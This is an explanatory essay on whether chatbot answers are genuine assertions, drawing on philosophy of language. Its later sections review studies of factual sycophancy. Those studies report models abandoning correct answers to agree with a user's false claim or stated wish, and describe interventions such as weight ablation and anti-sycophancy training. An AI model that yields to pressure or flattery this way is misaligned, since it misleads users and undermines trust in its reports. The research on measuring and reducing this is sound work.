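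We can't tell from a model's words alone whether it is asserting anything. The logician Gottlob Frege distinguished the content of a sentence from the force with which someone utters it. A speaker who says "If the museum is closed on Mondays, go on Tuesday" leaves open whether the museum is closed on Mondays. She asserts that it is closed only if she puts that part forward on its own, as true. J. L. Austin, who founded the study of speech acts (the things people do by speaking, such as warning, promising and asking), also distinguished the act from its effects on the hearer. A chatbot's answer can keep a user at home on Monday, but a misprint in a guidebook can have the same effect, so the effect doesn't show that the chatbot asserted anything.

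### Four accounts of assertion

The idea that asserting something is expressing a belief goes back at least to Kant, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Liars are a problem for this idea because they assert things they don't believe. Kent Bach and Robert Harnish therefore hold that a speaker who asserts something intends the hearer to take her words as a reason to think she believes it, which liars intend too. By this standard, a model asserts that a museum is closed only if it intends the user to take its words as a reason to think it believes that. Max Black and Donald Davidson suggested a simpler condition, that the speaker represents herself as believing what she says. A chatbot's flat statement may seem to meet this condition, but so may an actor's lines on stage, and it is hard to say what kind of "representing" would include the liar and exclude the actor.

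Robert Stalnaker starts from the conversation instead. People who talk to each other share a common ground, the claims they take for granted for the purposes of the conversation. An assertion proposes an addition to it. Let *C* be the set of all the possible situations that fit the common ground. If the hearer accepts *p*, the new set is

*C*′ = *C* ∩ {situations in which *p* is true}

Before the chatbot answers, *C* includes some situations in which the museum is open on Mondays and some in which it is closed. If the user accepts "closed", only the second kind remain, and she can ask which day to visit instead. The model's answer narrows *C* just as an attendant's would. But so would "Let's suppose it is closed on Mondays", since the common ground holds what people accept for the conversation, whether or not they believe it. Assertions, suppositions and conjectures can all meet Stalnaker's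 rules, so a model could meet them without asserting anything.

On the commitment account, asserting a proposition involves making some commitment to its truth. Marsili's *The definition of assertion* describes this view as influential. Speakers can commit more or less strongly. For example, "I think it is closed" commits a speaker to less than "It is definitely closed." Chatbots use such phrases fluently, but the phrases can strengthen or weaken a commitment only if there is someone to make it.

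Timothy Williamson proposed in 1996 that a norm defines assertion, roughly as the rules of chess define the game. On this view, to assert something is to perform a speech act subject to that norm. This makes it easy to see how a model's false answer could still be an assertion, but it requires an explanation of what makes a speaker subject to the norm.

### Breaking a norm and not being subject to one

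Philosophers disagree about what the norm is. The main candidates are these:

- The knowledge norm: assert something only if you know it.
- The belief norm: assert something only if you believe it.
- The justification norm: assert something only if you have adequate grounds for believing it.

Williamson defends the knowledge norm, which explains why it sounds wrong to tell someone "Your ticket did not win" before hearing the result of a lottery, however poor her chances were. But the norm seems too strict. Someone who reads the time from a café clock without realising it has stopped may be right by luck. He doesn't know the time, yet it seems proper for him to tell others. Jennifer Lackey describes a teacher who believes in creationism but tells her class that humans evolved, because she recognises that the evidence for evolution is better. Only the justification norm permits her to say this.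 The belief norm would let people assert their hunches.

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether ordinary speakers think an assertion must be true to be proper. John Turri found that most people thought a woman with a false but reasonable belief about her watch collection should not assert it. When later experimenters asked whether such an assertion was permissible, most people said yes. Neri Marsili and Alex Wiegmann found that participants in the earlier studies had interpreted "should" as being about what would serve the speaker's aims, not what she had a right to say. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the latest evidence favours norms that don't require truth, such as the justification norm, but the matter isn't settled.

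The model's first answer was "closed", but the museum is open. If the knowledge norm applies to the model, the answer breaks it, because nobody can know something false. If the justification norm applies, the answer might be acceptable, as long as most of the training texts that covered the museum's hours listed it as closed and this counts as having grounds. Under the belief norm, whether the answer is acceptable depends on whether the model believed it.

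Each of these verdicts assumes that the model is subject to the norm. A driver who parks in a bus lane breaks a rule, but a tree that falls across the lane does not, although both block the buses. DeVilling treats the model like the driver. He says that when it states that a meeting is at three o'clock without access to anyone's calendar, it makes an assertion, presents itself as in a position to know, and violates the norms that bind people who assert. Someone who thinks the model is more like the tree can agree that its statement is groundless and harmful, but will deny that it violated a norm.

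The model's accuracy cannot show which of these views is correct, because even a thousand groundless answers would violate the norm only if the model were subject to it.

### Descriptions and sanctions

In *AI assertion*, Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn argue that a system can assert only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are, and only if those it interacts with can sanction it. Models that have only learned to predict text fail the first requirement, since they continue a novel as readily as a news report. But developers can fine-tune a model for correctness, or for "groundedness", which roughly means keeping to what reliable sources support. Butlin and Viebahn accept that this may give its outputs a descriptive function.

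Butlin and Viebahn require sanctions for assertion because they see it as a social practice with norms. Such a practice holds together partly because people who break its norms face consequences. If a museum attendant keeps sending visitors away on days when the museum is open, the visitors will complain, her colleagues will stop asking her, and she will have a reason to check the schedule. Butlin and Viebahn argue that fine-tuned models cannot be sanctioned in this way. One reason to think so is that a model may apologise to a user who complains, but it loses nothing, and the next user talks to a model with the same weights. Developers do penalise wrong answers during training, but the user who received the wrong answer does not impose the penalty.

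A critic could point out that the writer of an anonymous letter makes assertions even though her readers cannot find her to complain. Butlin and Viebahn could reply that she is still the kind of speaker others can sanction, and that she hides to avoid it. That reply seems right, but it makes the model's exclusion less permanent. A company could build a chatbot that remembers each user, loses permission to answer questions about opening hours after a mistake, and works to get it back. Such a chatbot might satisfy the requirement, while another with the same weights and no memory would not. Whether "The museum is closed on Mondays" was an assertion would then depend partly on how the company had set up its product.

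### Something short of assertion

In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) take seriously both the thesis that at least some of what current chatbots produce is assertion and the objections to it, and conclude that we need a category between assertion and non-assertion. They get the idea from children, who do not go from babbling to full assertion in a single step. An eighteen-month-old might say "Gone!" when her cup is empty. Her father learns from her that the milk is finished and may answer, "Yes, all gone," but she cannot say how she knows or defend the claim if he doubts it. Williams and Bayne call this proto-assertion, and they count chatbots as proto-assertors.

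Treating a chatbot's answers as proto-assertions lets us account for the evidence on both sides. The answers inform people, respond to questions and fit together with other claims, much as assertions do, but the chatbot seems to lack something, and it is nearly the reverse of what the child lacks. She can see the empty cup and wants more milk, but can't yet give reasons. A chatbot can produce reasons at any length, but its critics doubt that it perceives, wants or takes responsibility for anything. The child will also grow out of proto-assertion. If the category covers both cases, it tells us that a speaker has some features of an asserter but not which ones, which a user needs to know when deciding whether to rely on "closed".

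### Speaking on someone else's behalf

When a press officer reads out a company's statement, the company makes the assertion, whatever the press officer thinks. Butlin and Viebahn point out that people can use AI systems to make proxy assertions of this kind. This is clearest when a person adopts the text. If a museum's director asks a chatbot to draft an email about Monday closing, reads the draft and sends it, she has asserted what it says. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, notes that even a philosopher who thinks all meaning comes from speakers' intentions can accept this, by treating the model as the director's instrument.

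Nobody reads a chatbot's answers before they reach the public, however. If the museum puts a chatbot on its own website, it has arguably authorised the chatbot to speak for it about opening hours, as it might authorise a new attendant. It is less plausible that the museum has asserted whatever the chatbot tells a visitor about the city's buses. With a general-purpose chatbot, the proxy view is hard to defend even for opening hours, because the developer has no position on when this museum opens. We would have to say that the developer asserted "closed" to a user, asserted "open" two minutes later because the user pasted in a notice, and kept asserting "closed" to everyone else.

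Williams and Bayne find the appeal to proxy assertion unsatisfactory as a general answer. It works best where some person or organisation has a view of its own for the model to pass on. (The law might make a company pay for the harm a chatbot's answer causes even if nobody asserted anything.)

### Assertion as make-believe

A more radical position denies that the model's sentences mean anything. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, collects three arguments for this from the philosophy of language. First, words refer to things through the right kind of causal or social connection, which chatbots may lack. Second, words get their meaning from what speakers intend to communicate, and chatbots have no such intentions. Third, speech follows conventions, and only someone who could have done otherwise can follow a convention. Bernard Williams made a similar point about sincerity: a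 speaker can assert something sincerely only if they could have chosen to assert insincerely. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue from intentions alone that the model's sentences are meaningless.

If these arguments succeed, it is puzzling that people learn so much from chatbots. Someone who asks a phone's digital assistant for the capital of Burkina Faso and gets the answer "Ouagadougou" has learned something. Mallory explains this with Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe. When children pretend the floor is lava, the carpet is a prop, because facts about the real carpet determine what the players should imagine. We can also use make-believe to learn about the props. Someone who hears that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot imagines Italy as a boot and learns where Crotone is. Mallory thinks chatbots work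 this way. The user imagines that a speaker has told her when the museum is closed. Whether she actually learns this depends on how reliable the system is, as with a measuring instrument.

Mallory applies this to ELIZA, an early chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist. Its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, was startled when his secretary, who had watched him write the program for months, began a conversation with it and soon asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum thought people who responded like this were deluded. Mallory finds it more plausible that she was imagining an intelligent listener while knowing there wasn't one.

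Most people who ask a model about opening hours would deny that they were pretending, but that isn't decisive, since people who talk about Italy's boot don't think of themselves as playing a game either. The claim that the model's words are literally meaningless is harder to defend. Leighton gives the example of a note that reads "It's raining", which somebody scribbled absent-mindedly without meaning to tell anyone anything. A passer-by can still take it as information about the weather and act on it. Maps and diagrams also have no intentions, yet people draw conclusions from them and correct them when they are wrong. If "The museum is closed on Mondays" has its ordinary meaning in the same way, we don't need make-believe to explain why it is false when the museum is open on Mondays. Fictionalism may still be right about the speaker. The sentence would be meaningful and false, but someone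 would have asserted it only in the make-believe.

### Respect for the listener

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, thinks that arguments from missing beliefs and intentions win too little. Suppose that a model cannot assert because it has no beliefs. Its defenders can call what it does "quasi-assertion" and maintain that this passes on knowledge in just the way that assertion does. Some of them compare an airport announcement by an employee with the same announcement, over the same loudspeaker, by a computer. Passengers learn about the delay equally well from either. Almotahari wants to show that the two really do work differently. His argument runs as follows:

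1. A cooperative speaker must have "discursive respect" for the listener.
2. Present-day models cannot have discursive respect.
3. So they cannot speak cooperatively.
4. To assert, one must be able to pass on knowledge in the way that fully successful human assertions do.
5. That ability requires the ability to speak cooperatively.
6. So present-day models cannot assert.

Discursive respect is a disposition to give proper weight to the listener's aims in the conversation and to speak accordingly. An attendant who has it will make sure she gives the visitor the right Monday hours. Almotahari defends the second step on ethical grounds. When two people cooperate and one shows the other this kind of consideration, the other ought to return it, or else he is "mooching". So if a model had discursive respect for us, we would owe it respect in return. Almotahari holds that we owe it none, and concludes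 that it has none for us. The argument is also meant to rule out talk of "quasi-respect", since a state that created no such obligation would not play the role of respect.

Con artists assert things without respecting anyone, but this is compatible with Almotahari's argument, which requires only that a speaker be *able* to cooperate. The second step is more vulnerable. There he infers what models are like from what we owe them, so anyone who is unsure whether we owe them anything should be equally unsure of the conclusion. This step also makes discursive respect seem hard to acquire, although Almotahari defines it as a disposition. A chatbot that asks which of two museums the user means, and warns her that the hours differ on public holidays, is behaving as though her purposes mattered. If the chatbot lacks respect because it doesn't really deliberate about her purposes, then the argument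 depends on deliberation, and the appeal to what we owe the chatbot adds little.

### Understanding other minds

In *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026), Tiehen argues that models can't have intentions about minds, which assertion requires. He leaves open whether they have other intentions. He starts from an analysis on which someone who asserts that it is raining utters a sentence with that meaning and intends the hearer to form a belief by recognising that very intention. Only a speaker with some understanding of beliefs and intentions could have such a complicated intention.

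Tiehen's reason for denying that models have this understanding comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguishes seeing that two things go together from knowing what would happen if one intervened. Church records from Murcia in Spain, from 1600 to 1836, show that the probability of rain on a given day was 71% higher if the church had prayed for rain in the previous month. The likely explanation is drought, which led people to pray and which also tended to end in rain. So although

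P(rain | prayer) > P(rain)

it does not follow that

P(rain | do(prayer)) > P(rain)

where do(prayer) means that someone makes the praying happen regardless of the weather. Statistics of the first kind never settle by themselves which causal story is correct. Pearl concludes that a system can't learn about causes from such statistics unless it has some causal assumptions to begin with, and standard deep learning models have none. Tiehen adds that to understand belief is to understand what causes beliefs and what beliefs cause. A model that doesn't understand causes therefore doesn't understand beliefs, cannot intend to produce one in a user, and cannot assert.

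He recognises that models do fairly well on tests of this understanding, such as predicting that a person with a false belief will act on it. But he says they probably do so by a different mechanism from ours and fail to show a kind of behaviour we would expect if they really understood other minds.

Tiehen acknowledges that the premise about causes is disputable. The text that a model learns from contains people's statements about causes and reports of experiments in which somebody intervened, as well as records of events that happen together, like rain and prayer. A person who has never run an experiment can learn from a book that drought led the people of Murcia to pray. Tiehen could answer that this person already understood causation before reading the book. Even so, his analysis of assertion may demand too much. Leighton points to two-year-olds, who communicate intelligibly long before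 anyone can plausibly credit them with intending other people to recognize their intentions.

### Does the answer depend on the theory?

Leighton thinks that these disputes have little to do with what models do. Most participants agree that a model's output helps people coordinate, supports some conclusions and not others, and changes when someone corrects it. They disagree about what else a speaker needs, and each theory excludes models by adding its own requirement. Leighton suggests starting from what the theories share and adding a further requirement only when some purpose calls for it. For example, we can explain how a tourist planned her week with a chatbot's help without asking whether it had intentions about her beliefs, but we need to know much more about the chatbot to decide whether it deserves blame for her wasted journey.

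Leighton also distinguishes responding to norms from owning them. A model responds to norms if it tracks them, adjusts to them and repairs its mistakes in ways that keep the conversation going. It would own them if it treated its claims as commitments for which others could hold it accountable. Leighton thinks that models already respond to norms but lack the capacities to own them. On this view, "closed" was a real contribution to the conversation, which the user could properly challenge, but not a claim for which the model was answerable.

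A philosopher who thinks that meaning comes from intentions will object that this starting point is not neutral. Leighton himself calls the shared core pragmatist, the name of one of the competing approaches. It is also unclear what counts as responding to a norm. A model that gives way to every "Are you sure?" adjusts and keeps the conversation going, but it is responding to challenges, not to norms. So whether Leighton is right about a given model depends partly on how selective it is about which challenges it gives way to.

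His advice to consider our purposes does not make the answer arbitrary. If a user wants to know whether she can refer a sceptical friend to the chatbot for a defence of the claim, the commitment account is the relevant one, and whether the chatbot can defend the claim is a matter of fact.

### Moore's paradox

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though both halves could be true. This absurdity is a well-known sign of the belief norm. The usual explanation is that someone who asserts the first half represents herself as believing it, and then denies that she does. If she were only reading the first half aloud, she could add that she didn't believe it without any absurdity.

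In *Assertion and Belief* (October 2026), Zheng, Cao and colleagues used this to test whether language models connect assertion with belief. They made three sentences from each of 200 simple statements, such as "The side gate is closed". One was Moore's kind ("The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that"), one was coherent ("…but that's okay") and one was a contradiction ("…but it isn't"). They told each model that someone called Robin had sincerely said the sentence, and asked whether what she said made sense. They tested twelve models (four Qwen3.5, four K2-Horizon, three Gemma 4 and Claude Haiku 5.5), with and without written reasoning before the answer.

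Overall, the models accepted the coherent sentences most often, Moore's sentences less often and the contradictions least often. People rank them in the same order. Rewording Moore's sentences, or inserting material between their two halves, did not generally make the models accept them more often, so the models were not just reacting to a familiar string of words.

The researchers then kept Robin's words but moved her to a classroom, where each pupil had to read out the line on a worksheet and add a comment. Her line was "The side gate is closed", and she said, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." Acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points when the models reasoned first and 40 when they did not. For the coherent sentence, it rose by only 6 and 15 points. Acceptance also changed little for "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", in which Robin speaks the first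 half for herself, falling by 4 points with reasoning and rising by 10 without. Most of the models therefore distinguished between asserting a sentence and reading it out.

Zheng and colleagues also tested where these judgements came from. They described twelve situations that differed in the facts, Robin's evidence, her beliefs and what she was doing. They asked each model how likely she was to say various things in each situation and, separately, which situations she was likely to be in if she said each of them. In one situation, Robin has checked that something is true, but a feeling makes her believe that it isn't. For example, she has seen the inspection results for a glass skywalk but still expects the glass to give way. The justification norm would let her say that the skywalk is safe, while the belief norm would let her say that it isn't. The Qwen, Gemma and Claude models' answers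 mostly fit the belief norm. With reasoning, the K2 models' answers fit the two norms about equally.

If the models judged Moore's sentence by thinking about what a speaker would say, their two sets of answers should match. They matched in every situation in only 4 of the 24 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Typically, a model answered that Robin would never say the sentence in some situation, then named that situation as likely when told that she had said it. Reasoning made this more common. Across the model families, it happened in 2% to 34% of the situations where it could have when the models answered directly, and in 27% to 58% when they reasoned first.

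The models' written reasoning suggests an explanation. Qwen and Claude named Moore in more than 89% of their chains of reasoning. When Robin's sentence came without a context, 70% of all chains went straight from a rule, such as "sincere assertion implies belief", to rejecting the sentence. In all 1,741 chains, no model worked out from Robin's evidence and beliefs what she was entitled to assert. In the skywalk case, the context made the sentence acceptable, but Claude still used the rule to reject it about half the time. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models seem to have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than a requirement on speakers. They caution that written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer, and they tested only English sentences built from templates.

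The finding about the belief norm is also ambiguous. The models rated how *likely* Robin was to say something, not whether she had a right to say it. People who trust a feeling over the evidence usually say what they feel, so a model that predicts people well could give these ratings without accepting any norm.

The questions were also all about Robin. The study shows that these models link assertion with belief when they judge what someone else has said, though not by the route Zheng and colleagues were looking for. It does not show that the models are bound by that link when they answer questions themselves. A television commentator can know the offside rule without being subject to it, and a child whose family expects her to mean what she says can be bound by that norm before she can state it.

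Chatbots sometimes produce something close to Moore's sentence on their own account. One might answer, "The museum is closed on Mondays. As a language model, I don't have beliefs." We would be baffled if a museum attendant said the equivalent. If we aren't baffled when a chatbot says it, perhaps we are treating the first sentence like the line on Robin's worksheet, as something the chatbot passes on without vouching for it. Or perhaps we take it as an assertion and ignore the disclaimer.

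### Is the museum answer an assertion?

In a talk on machine communication, Marsili proposed that artificial utterances satisfy different conceptions of assertion to different degrees. That would explain why models can seem both to assert and not to assert. The table applies the accounts to "The museum is closed on Mondays", the first answer in the museum conversation, which comes from a general-purpose chatbot that developers have fine-tuned for correctness.

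| Account | Is the answer an assertion? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Expressing a belief | Disputed | Whether the model has a belief to express, or intends the user to think it has one |
| Adding to the common ground | It does what an assertion does, but so would a supposition | Whether the user accepts it for the conversation |
| Undertaking a commitment | Disputed | Whether the model can owe anyone a defence or a withdrawal |
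| Being subject to a norm | Disputed | Whether the norm applies to the model, not whether the answer meets it |
| Butlin and Viebahn | No | Its users would have to be able to sanction the model |
| Williams and Bayne | A proto-assertion | Whether partial likeness to an asserter is enough, as with a small child |
| Proxy assertion | Probably not; more plausibly yes on the museum's own website | Whether someone has authorised the chatbot to speak for them about opening hours |
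| Mallory | Only in make-believe | Whether the user imagines a speaker |
| Almotahari | No | The model would need respect for what the user is trying to find out |
| Tiehen | No | The model would need to understand causes, and through them minds |
| Leighton | A real contribution, but not one the model answers for | What we want the classification for |

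## Do models change their answers because of evidence or because of pressure?

Some of these accounts of assertion depend on how a model responds to challenges. On Leighton's account, for example, it matters how selective the model is about which challenges it gives way to. Revising for a reason requires the same selectivity, so the most direct behavioural test is whether a model changes its answer when given good evidence and keeps it when the user merely insists. A tester needs both kinds of conversation, because a model that never changed its answer would pass a test that used only insistence, and one that always changed its answer would pass a test that used only good evidence.

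### Judging a change by its grounds

Suppose the museum is closed on Mondays, but its official notice lists Monday hours because of a printing error. A model that reads the notice and changes its correct answer of "closed" to "open" is now wrong, but it has done what a sensible visitor would do. In version A of our example, the model changed a false answer to a true one with hardly any grounds.

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) judge an update by the support available when the model answers, not by whether the new answer is correct. The model can't check its answer against the correct one, so judging it by the outcome would penalize it for lacking information it could not get and reward it for luck.

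The available support includes information the model already has. If a professor says that 7 × 8 is 54, anyone who can multiply has grounds to disagree, so this standard doesn't require a model to defer to everyone with a title. We could use Bayes's rule to calculate exactly how much the model should change its confidence, but only if we knew how confident it was beforehand and how informative the source was. In ordinary conversation we usually know neither, so researchers compare cases where the support is clearly strong with cases where it is clearly weak.

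Factual sycophancy is a failure by this standard. The model endorses a claim that it would reject if the user didn't appear to believe it. Earlier researchers mostly traced this to training on human ratings, which rewards agreement with the user. Shapira and colleagues think this explanation puts too much emphasis on the user. They propose that the model is doing ordinary in-context updating but gives the user's word too much weight.

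### The same claim from different sources

Shapira and colleagues tested two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and asked them again with a sentence endorsing a wrong option. They chose the wrong option that another model, Llama-3.3-70B, had found most plausible. They kept the claim the same but varied its source. The user might say "I believe the answer is C" or attribute the answer to a friend, a professor, a textbook or several independent sources. In one condition, the answer came from a lookup tool that the model itself had called.

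The models sometimes adopted the false answer from every kind of source. Apparently credible sources swayed them far more often than the user's belief did, though an unsupported belief swayed them more when it came from the user than when it came from a friend. When the prompt described a source as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, the models followed it more often as the percentage rose. In another test, the user and an outside source endorsed different wrong answers in the same prompt. When the models changed their answers, they sided more often with the source that seemed more trustworthy. If training had only taught them to agree with the user, we would expect them to side with the user.

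When the user merely reported that a lookup tool had returned an answer, most models followed it nearly as often as when they had called the tool themselves. This looks less like careful weighing of evidence, because a user can misread a result or make one up.

### Public and private answers

A model might also agree with a user because the user will see its answer, as an employee might agree with her manager in a meeting but not in an anonymous survey. To test this, Shapira and colleagues told the models in some conversations that the user would see the answer and could reply, and in others that only an independent grader would see it. In both conditions, they said that the score depended only on factual correctness. The user's false belief shifted the answers by a similar amount in both.

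This could have happened because the models ignored the instructions, so the researchers checked whether the models had understood who would see the answer and also added a second decision to the task. Choosing RELAY earned points only if the user received the response, while SAFE earned a fixed number regardless. When RELAY was worth 0.8 and SAFE 0.4, RELAY was the better choice if the user would see the response, and SAFE was better if not. In other versions SAFE was better either way, so the researchers could detect a model that chose RELAY whenever the user would see the response. Shapira and colleagues report that the models understood who would see the answer and used that information when it affected which choice was better.

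So the models don't seem to be adjusting their answers to whoever is watching. But training on human approval could still have produced a habit of agreeing, which may persist even when no one is watching.

### Less sycophantic or just more stubborn?

A model can score well on a sycophancy test by rarely changing its answers for any reason. To check for this, Shapira and colleagues added questions that a model had answered wrongly, and the user or a credible source then suggested the right answer. Opus 5 adopted the right answer in 21% of cases when the user suggested it and in 27% when a credible source did. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%.

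Half of the suggestions were true, so these acceptance rates are not error rates. If the two halves count equally, Sonnet 5 must have accepted at least 96% of the credible sources' false suggestions to reach 98% overall. Opus 5 must have rejected at least 46% of their true suggestions, even if it never accepted a false one. The acceptance rates for credible sources and users differed by 20 percentage points for Sonnet 5 and 6 for Opus 5. A benchmark that measured only deference to the user would rank Opus 5 far ahead without showing how often it rejected true suggestions.

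Opus 5 may simply start out more confident in its answers. To rule out such differences between models, the researchers also changed one model at a time. They instructed four frontier models not to be overly agreeable with the user, and they altered the activations of two small open models. The more a change reduced a model's deference to the user, the more it also reduced the model's willingness to follow credible sources, although the instructions had mentioned only the user. The two reductions had a correlation of 0.87 for the frontier models and 0.90 for the open ones.

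### Removing the weights behind deference

The next experiment looked for the cause inside two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each model, Shapira and colleagues collected 512 conversations in which it had given in to an unsupported user. They then estimated, for each weight *w*, how setting it to zero would affect the model's tendency to give in:

Δ = −*w* × ∂ℓ/∂*w*

Here ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability of the deferential reply, and ∂ℓ/∂*w* is the rate at which ℓ changes as *w* increases. If *w* is 0.2 and the rate is −3, then Δ is 0.6, which would make the reply a little over half as likely as before. A single weight in a real model usually has a much smaller effect. The researchers protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions. Of the billions of weights, they then set 1,000 of the highest-scoring unprotected ones to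 zero.

Both models gave in less often when a user pushed back after a correct answer. Llama's rate fell from 84.7% to 48.6%, and Qwen's fell from 38.1% to 14.8%. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size had almost no effect. On twelve tests of general ability, neither model's score fell by more than four percentage points.

The models also became less responsive to credible sources, although no such source had appeared in the conversations used to choose the weights. When Llama was wrong and a reliable source gave the right answer, the source typically multiplied Llama's odds on that answer by about 460 before the intervention and about 17 after it. When Llama was right and a user endorsed a wrong answer, the odds on the wrong answer rose by a factor of about 270 before the intervention and 38 after it. On a log scale, Llama's response to correct answers from the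 source shrank by 53% and its response to the user's mistakes by 35%. Qwen's responses shrank by 25% and 42%, respectively.

The researchers then chose a new set of weights using only examples with reliable sources. In Llama, 39% of these weights were also in the original set, compared with 30% in Qwen. The overlap was 85% in Llama and 70% in Qwen when they repeated the original selection with different examples, and only about 1% when they chose weights for plain factual recall.

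If some of the same weights support both deference and warranted updating, developers can't remove the deference by switching off a separate part of the model. It is also harder to claim that a model has a rational process for accepting evidence and a separate social one for giving in to people. An optimist can conclude that sycophancy is a misfire of a useful capacity, as gullibility is in people, who fall for liars using the same ability that lets them learn from reliable friends. A sceptic can reply that whether a model accepts a correction or caves in, it is only producing whatever answer the context puts forward.

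The overlap doesn't settle whether the model meets Boghossian's condition. The model would meet it only if the shared weights helped it represent one thing as supporting another, and the experiment shows only that its answers depend on those weights. Also, well over half of the weights in each set were not shared.

Another part of the experiment favours the sceptic, at least for these two models. Some users said they *wanted* the wrong answer, for example "I'd be pleased if you said" B. By Hieronymi's distinction, a wish gives the model a reason to say B but no reason to think B is true. Yet Llama gave in to wishes 57.7% of the time and to reworded statements of belief or doubt 57.6% of the time. Qwen gave in to wishes 73.6% of the time and to beliefs or doubts only 50.6%. If the models had treated the user's words as testimony, beliefs should have moved them much more than wishes.

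Llama, however, showed some sensitivity to the difference. When told to consider whether a claim was correct before agreeing, it gave in less often, at rates of 4.3% for wishes and 29.5% for beliefs or doubts. The instruction also lowered its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 57.0% to 35.9%.

### What anti-sycophancy training does to updating

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) examines whether developers can train deference away without making a model ignore evidence. The study used four small open models and four sets of questions, covering common misconceptions, little-known people and things, fact-checking, and algebra. After the model answered, it received one of three messages. One named a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?" Another supplied a reference note supporting the right answer. The third contained the same note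 but began with "I think", as if it were the user's opinion.

The researchers measured two rates before any training. Unsupported yielding is the share of right answers that became wrong under pressure, and rational updating is the share of wrong answers that became right after evidence. These are the averages over the four sets of questions:

| Model | Unsupported yielding | Rational updating, reference note | Rational updating, same note as user's opinion |
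|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Qwen3-8B comes closest to the pattern we would expect from a system that revises for reasons. On algebra, it yielded to pressure only 3.9% of the time and corrected itself 67.3% of the time when shown a worked solution. For any model, these two rates come from different questions, and the ones it got wrong were probably harder for it, so we can't simply subtract one rate from the other.

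The algebra problems also show how much the label on the evidence matters. A reader who follows a worked solution can see that it is right, whoever wrote it, whereas it is reasonable to trust a reference note about an obscure musician more than a user's recollection. Llama-3.1-8B updated at almost the same rate when the solution was labelled a reference note (79.8%) as when it was labelled the user's opinion (77.8%). Gemma's rate fell from 75.9% to 51.9%, so Gemma seems to have relied heavily on how the message introduced the solution.

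Ma and colleagues then trained the models on pairs of replies, making the better reply in each pair more likely. When the better replies were those that held firm under pressure, Llama-3.1-8B yielded 32.9 percentage points less on the fact-checking questions, but it also updated its answers from reference notes 53.7 points less. Training it to accept evidence on the algebra problems raised updating by 15.0 points and yielding to pressure by 11.7.

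Training on both kinds of pair sometimes avoided the problem. On the fact-checking questions, it reduced Llama-3.1-8B's yielding by 26.4 points and slightly increased its updating. But in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, the two abilities did not improve together. Qwen3-8B, which initially yielded least, yielded more on every set after training to resist pressure.

Using a different method from Shapira and colleagues, the researchers also found a mechanism shared by yielding and updating. On the misconception questions, they picked out the 50 neurons that contributed most to yielding and the 50 that contributed most to updating. Depending on the model, 32 to 45 neurons were in both groups.

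This study never gave the models misleading evidence, so a model could score high on rational updating by copying whatever answer a reference note gave, without understanding why the note supported it. The two rates also miss version A of our example, where a bare doubt moves the model from a wrong answer to a right one. That change is unwarranted, but one rate counts only right answers lost under pressure, and the other counts only wrong answers corrected by evidence.

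### Crossing evidence with pressure

Belief-R, a 2024 benchmark by Bryan Wilie and colleagues, was an early test of whether language models revise a conclusion when new premises call for it. In *BeliefScope*, Guo and Cui (2026) observe that benchmarks like this don't vary evidence and social pressure independently for the same claim. If a user supplies evidence and also demands a particular answer, and the model changes its answer, researchers can't tell which caused the change.

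BeliefScope varies evidence and pressure separately. Each of its 36 scenarios concerns one claim, such as that a patient should receive antibiotics, and comes in four versions: with evidence only, pressure only, both or neither. The pressure comes from someone such as a manager or customer, who asks for a conclusion without adding any relevant fact. In the versions without evidence, a comparison text takes its place, pointing towards the same conclusion but not bearing on whether it is true. The effect of evidence is the average of two differences, the one it makes with pressure and the one it makes without. The effect of pressure is calculated the same way.

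The models gave a probability for the claim, a verdict (support, oppose or uncertain) and a recommendation on a five-point scale. Verdicts have an order but no natural numerical values, so Guo and Cui compare them in pairs. Suppose a model answers "support" all three times when it has evidence for the claim, and "support", "uncertain", "uncertain" when it has none. Pairing each answer given with evidence with each answer given without it makes nine pairs. The answer moves towards the evidence in six, stays the same in three and moves away in none. The effect is therefore 6/9, or 0.67, on a scale from −1 to 1.

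Evidence had an effect of 0.35 on Qwen3-8B's verdicts, and pressure had an effect of 0.12. On its recommendations, the effect of evidence was −0.04, not reliably different from zero, and the effect of pressure was 0.18. So evidence mostly changed what Qwen judged to be true, while pressure had more effect than evidence on what it advised. This might reflect the difference between believing a claim and accepting it for the purpose at hand. Llama-3.1-8B did not show this pattern, because neither evidence nor pressure had a clear overall effect on its recommendations.

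In their recommendations, both models on average became more favourable to the claim whether the evidence supported or opposed it. Llama's probabilities showed a similar tendency. A person who weighs evidence badly may give it too much or too little weight, but she doesn't usually become surer that a patient needs antibiotics after reading evidence that he doesn't. The verdicts, however, moved in the right direction on average in both kinds of scenario, so the models could use the evidence better in some response formats than in others.

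Guo and Cui also tried instructing models to resist pressure. The instruction reduced Gemma3-12B's movement in the requested direction by 9.0 points on the probability scale, but increased its total movement under pressure by 6.7 points because the model had begun to move in the opposite direction. A combined instruction, which also told the model to update on evidence, worked better and raised its response to evidence under pressure by 23.5 points.

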